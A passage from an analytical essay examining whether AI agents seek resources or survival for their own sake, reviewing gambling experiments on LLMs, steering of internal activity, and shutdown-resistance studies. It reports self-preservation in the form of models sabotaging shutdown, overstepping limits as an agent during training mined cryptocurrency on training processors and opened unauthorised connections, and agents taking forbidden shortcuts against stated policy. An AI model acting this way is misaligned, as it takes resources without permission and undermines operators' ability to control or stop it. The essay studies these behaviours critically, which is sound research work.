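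Suppose one model chooses a harmful meme 90 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and neither reacts to removals. Over 100 rounds each, the first has about 27 removals and the second about 6. Most of the rounds after a removal belong to the first model, so the pooled rate of harmful choices is 77 per cent after removals and 51 per cent after clean rounds. Pooling can therefore produce a gap almost as large as the real one even if no agent responds to punishment.

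The models chose harmful posts no less often when the researchers told them that half of such posts would be removed, instead of 30 per cent. This is better evidence that they were insensitive to the penalty. A habit of choosing provocative content would explain the result, and so would a mistaken belief about how much such content earns. In both cases the fixed tendency concerns a kind of post rather than the resource itself.

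### Models that gamble

The closest thing to evidence of a craving comes from a gambling experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave each of six small or older models $100 to play a slot machine. Each bet had a 30 per cent chance of paying back three times the stake, so a model lost an average of 10 per cent of what it bet. It could stop at any time, and the best choice was to stop at once.

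When every bet was $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1 per cent of games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rates ranged from 5 to 72 per cent, and the share of their money that they bet rose by 58 per cent on average after a loss. With fixed bets, that share rose by 10 per cent, only because the same $10 was a larger part of a smaller balance.

The researchers traced most of this to the freedom to choose a new stake each round. Llama 3.1 8B, the most extreme case, went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when every bet was $70, in 5 per cent when it chose a single stake at the start, and in 85 per cent when it could choose a new stake each round, up to the same limit. Part of the difference arose because the model never placed a bet in many of the games with fixed stakes.

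In a second game, asking the models to set their own profit goals roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 per cent. The models often raised their goals during play, so the goals didn't work as stopping points.

The models' behaviour does resemble compulsive gambling, but Lee and colleagues say that "addiction-like" describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that a model experiences craving. A learned craving as defined here doesn't require experience either, so the models could still have one. The result of the behaviour counts against a craving for money, because an agent that wanted money for its own sake, and could do the sums, would keep its $100. Ross and Spurrett made a similar point about people, saying that problem gamblers use money to gamble.

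A craving for gambling is harder to rule out. The experiments changed how the models could bet, but not what the winnings could be used for, which a test of final value would have to change. However, an explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting in every model that had such a gap, which suggests that the pattern isn't fixed. Some of the bankruptcies may therefore come from a poor understanding of the player's goal.

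The researchers also looked inside the two models whose internal activity they could access. They calculated the average difference in activity between rounds with unusually high bets and rounds with unusually low ones. Adding that difference to the model's activity while it was deciding raised its bets, and removing the same component lowered them. Adding a different pattern, which they had used to predict how aggressively the model would bet, had no effect on the bets. So a pattern that is useful for monitoring a tendency may not cause it. Even the pattern that changed the bets doesn't show the reason for the larger bets.

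### Unrequested mining during training

One striking report of resource-seeking comes from an agent's training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an open language-model agent trained partly by reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated computer environments. During training, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a break-in or a configuration error, but when they checked the times against their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

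The agent used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. In another case, it opened an unauthorised connection to a machine outside the network. No task included instructions to do either, and the developers say neither was required.

The developers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. That description is odd, because an instrumental action serves some further goal and this behaviour didn't help with the task. The agent might have valued money for its own sake or expected to need it later. It might also have been trying commands roughly at random, or reproducing a sequence common in text about servers. The developers report no test that would distinguish these explanations, such as checking whether the agent kept track of the coins or stopped when they were worthless.

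The developers describe violations that came and went with no clear pattern over time. This doesn't support the explanation that reinforcement strengthened mining, even if mining did nothing useful, because it happened to occur in successful runs. In that case, mining should have become more frequent as training went on. The developers also don't say how often violations occurred, so the mining may have been a chance event, since even a rare and pointless sequence of actions will sometimes appear across a very large number of training runs.

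The incident still matters for safety because the mining used real processors, whatever the agent's reason. Unlike the behaviour in the benchmarks, it also happened without anyone designing a scenario to provoke it. But it is weaker evidence about motive than the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts, where researchers changed one thing and saw the behaviour change as a result.

### Ambiguity, test awareness and imitation

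Agents may seem to want resources or survival when they are only confused about their instructions. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working through maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, repeated the experiment in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when instructed to allow the shutdown, the model failed to comply immediately in 16 per cent of runs. Its written reasoning in those runs was that it needed to finish the problems or save its progress.

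They then specified that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in every run when they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each version.

Their other change was a kind of devaluation. They restored the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the task was done, when staying on was no longer useful. All three models complied every time. LeCun said the coffee robot would behave this way after delivering the coffee.

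Palisade found that clarifying its own instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also reports that behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put standing rules.

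Ambiguity and instrumental reasoning can both apply here. If a model is told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, ambiguity explains why it puts the task first. Its reason for then disabling the shutdown is instrumental, because being switched off would stop it from finishing. A craving for survival becomes a less plausible explanation, since it shouldn't disappear when the task is complete.

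In the workplace tests, ambiguity explains only some of the shortcuts. A vague policy raised the count from 4 to 14, but blocking the official route raised it to 37 even though the ban was still explicit. In 69 of the 83 runs with a real shortcut, before acting, the agent had opened the policy or another document stating the limits, and in nearly all the others it had seen a warning from one of the tools. Some agents may still have misunderstood what they read.

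Awareness of being tested could distort the results in either direction, because an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual or may treat the obstacle as a puzzle it is meant to get around. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes raised the possibility that the real puzzle in the shutdown experiment was to finish the maths despite the warning. In the workplace tests, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear statements that the agent suspected a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs. The agent took no shortcut in 10 of those runs. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a safety test and took the shortcut anyway.

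Searching a model's output can't reveal suspicions that it doesn't write down, so the true number could be much higher. But this is a weak objection to the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts. Both versions look equally like tests, so awareness of being tested could explain the drop from 17 to 1 only if it made agents avoid just the useless shortcuts. The objection is stronger against the meme market and the slot machine, which are obviously games. A model told that it will be eliminated unless it scores enough points may be playing the part of a desperate contestant.

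Role-playing suggests the third explanation, which is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about getting rich, saving for hard times and gambling. A model could pick up an attitude to money from this text without forecasting a need for money or being rewarded for gathering it.

Fortune (2026) reports experiments at the University of California in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down. One explanation researchers suggested was that the models reproduce patterns in human data, since people try to save those they love and even strangers. This makes it plausible that models also imitate other human attitudes, but the experiments did not involve money.

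Lee and colleagues tested a narrow form of imitation by including in the prompt an example game in which the player raises the stakes. The example increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. They conclude that imitation explains little of the effect of free betting. That conclusion is fair for imitation of examples in the prompt, but the test may miss imitation learned in training, since a single example may add little to a model already trained on thousands of stories about gamblers.

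A tendency to seek resources could come from imitation rather than reinforcement, which would leave open whether the model values the resources for their own sake. A model that imitates a miser will keep useless money, while one that imitates a careful shopkeeper will keep only what the shop may need. To test whether imitation is the cause, researchers could invent a resource that appears in no human text, much as Wolfe used poker chips with his chimpanzees. They could make it useful in training and then make it worthless. If the agent kept collecting it to its own disadvantage, human attitudes to that resource couldn't be the reason. They could also run the same test on the model before its reinforcement training, to check that the tendency was new.

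### Turner's two predictions

Turner predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. None of these studies tests this, because none compares steering towards power with steering towards anything else. Hopman and colleagues found that a little encouragement in the prompt has a large effect, but a fair test would also need equally strong encouragement towards something unrelated to power, such as tidiness. Similarly, the experiment in which added activity made two models bet more doesn't show whether betting is easier to increase than, say, politeness. Gwern's reply that language models are easy to steer towards almost anything also remains open.

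The second prediction was that agents would seek power in unfamiliar situations, in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan. On the surface, much of this has happened. Agents took credits from other teams and changed the controls on their own machines, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. ROME's mining fits the description even better, because it served no task the developers could identify, although it happened during training, not in a new situation afterwards.

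But an agent that only wants to finish its present job would also fit this prediction. It has no larger plan because the job is small, and it takes what it needs when the official route fails. Turner's explanation also requires agents to keep seeking power when it no longer helps. In the workplace tests, they almost entirely stopped when it no longer helped, and in the shutdown experiments, they complied with shutdown once their work was done. The prediction has therefore come partly true without supporting the theory behind it. ROME is the only case here that might still support the theory. To test this, its developers would have to reproduce the mining, then make the coins worthless and see whether it continues.
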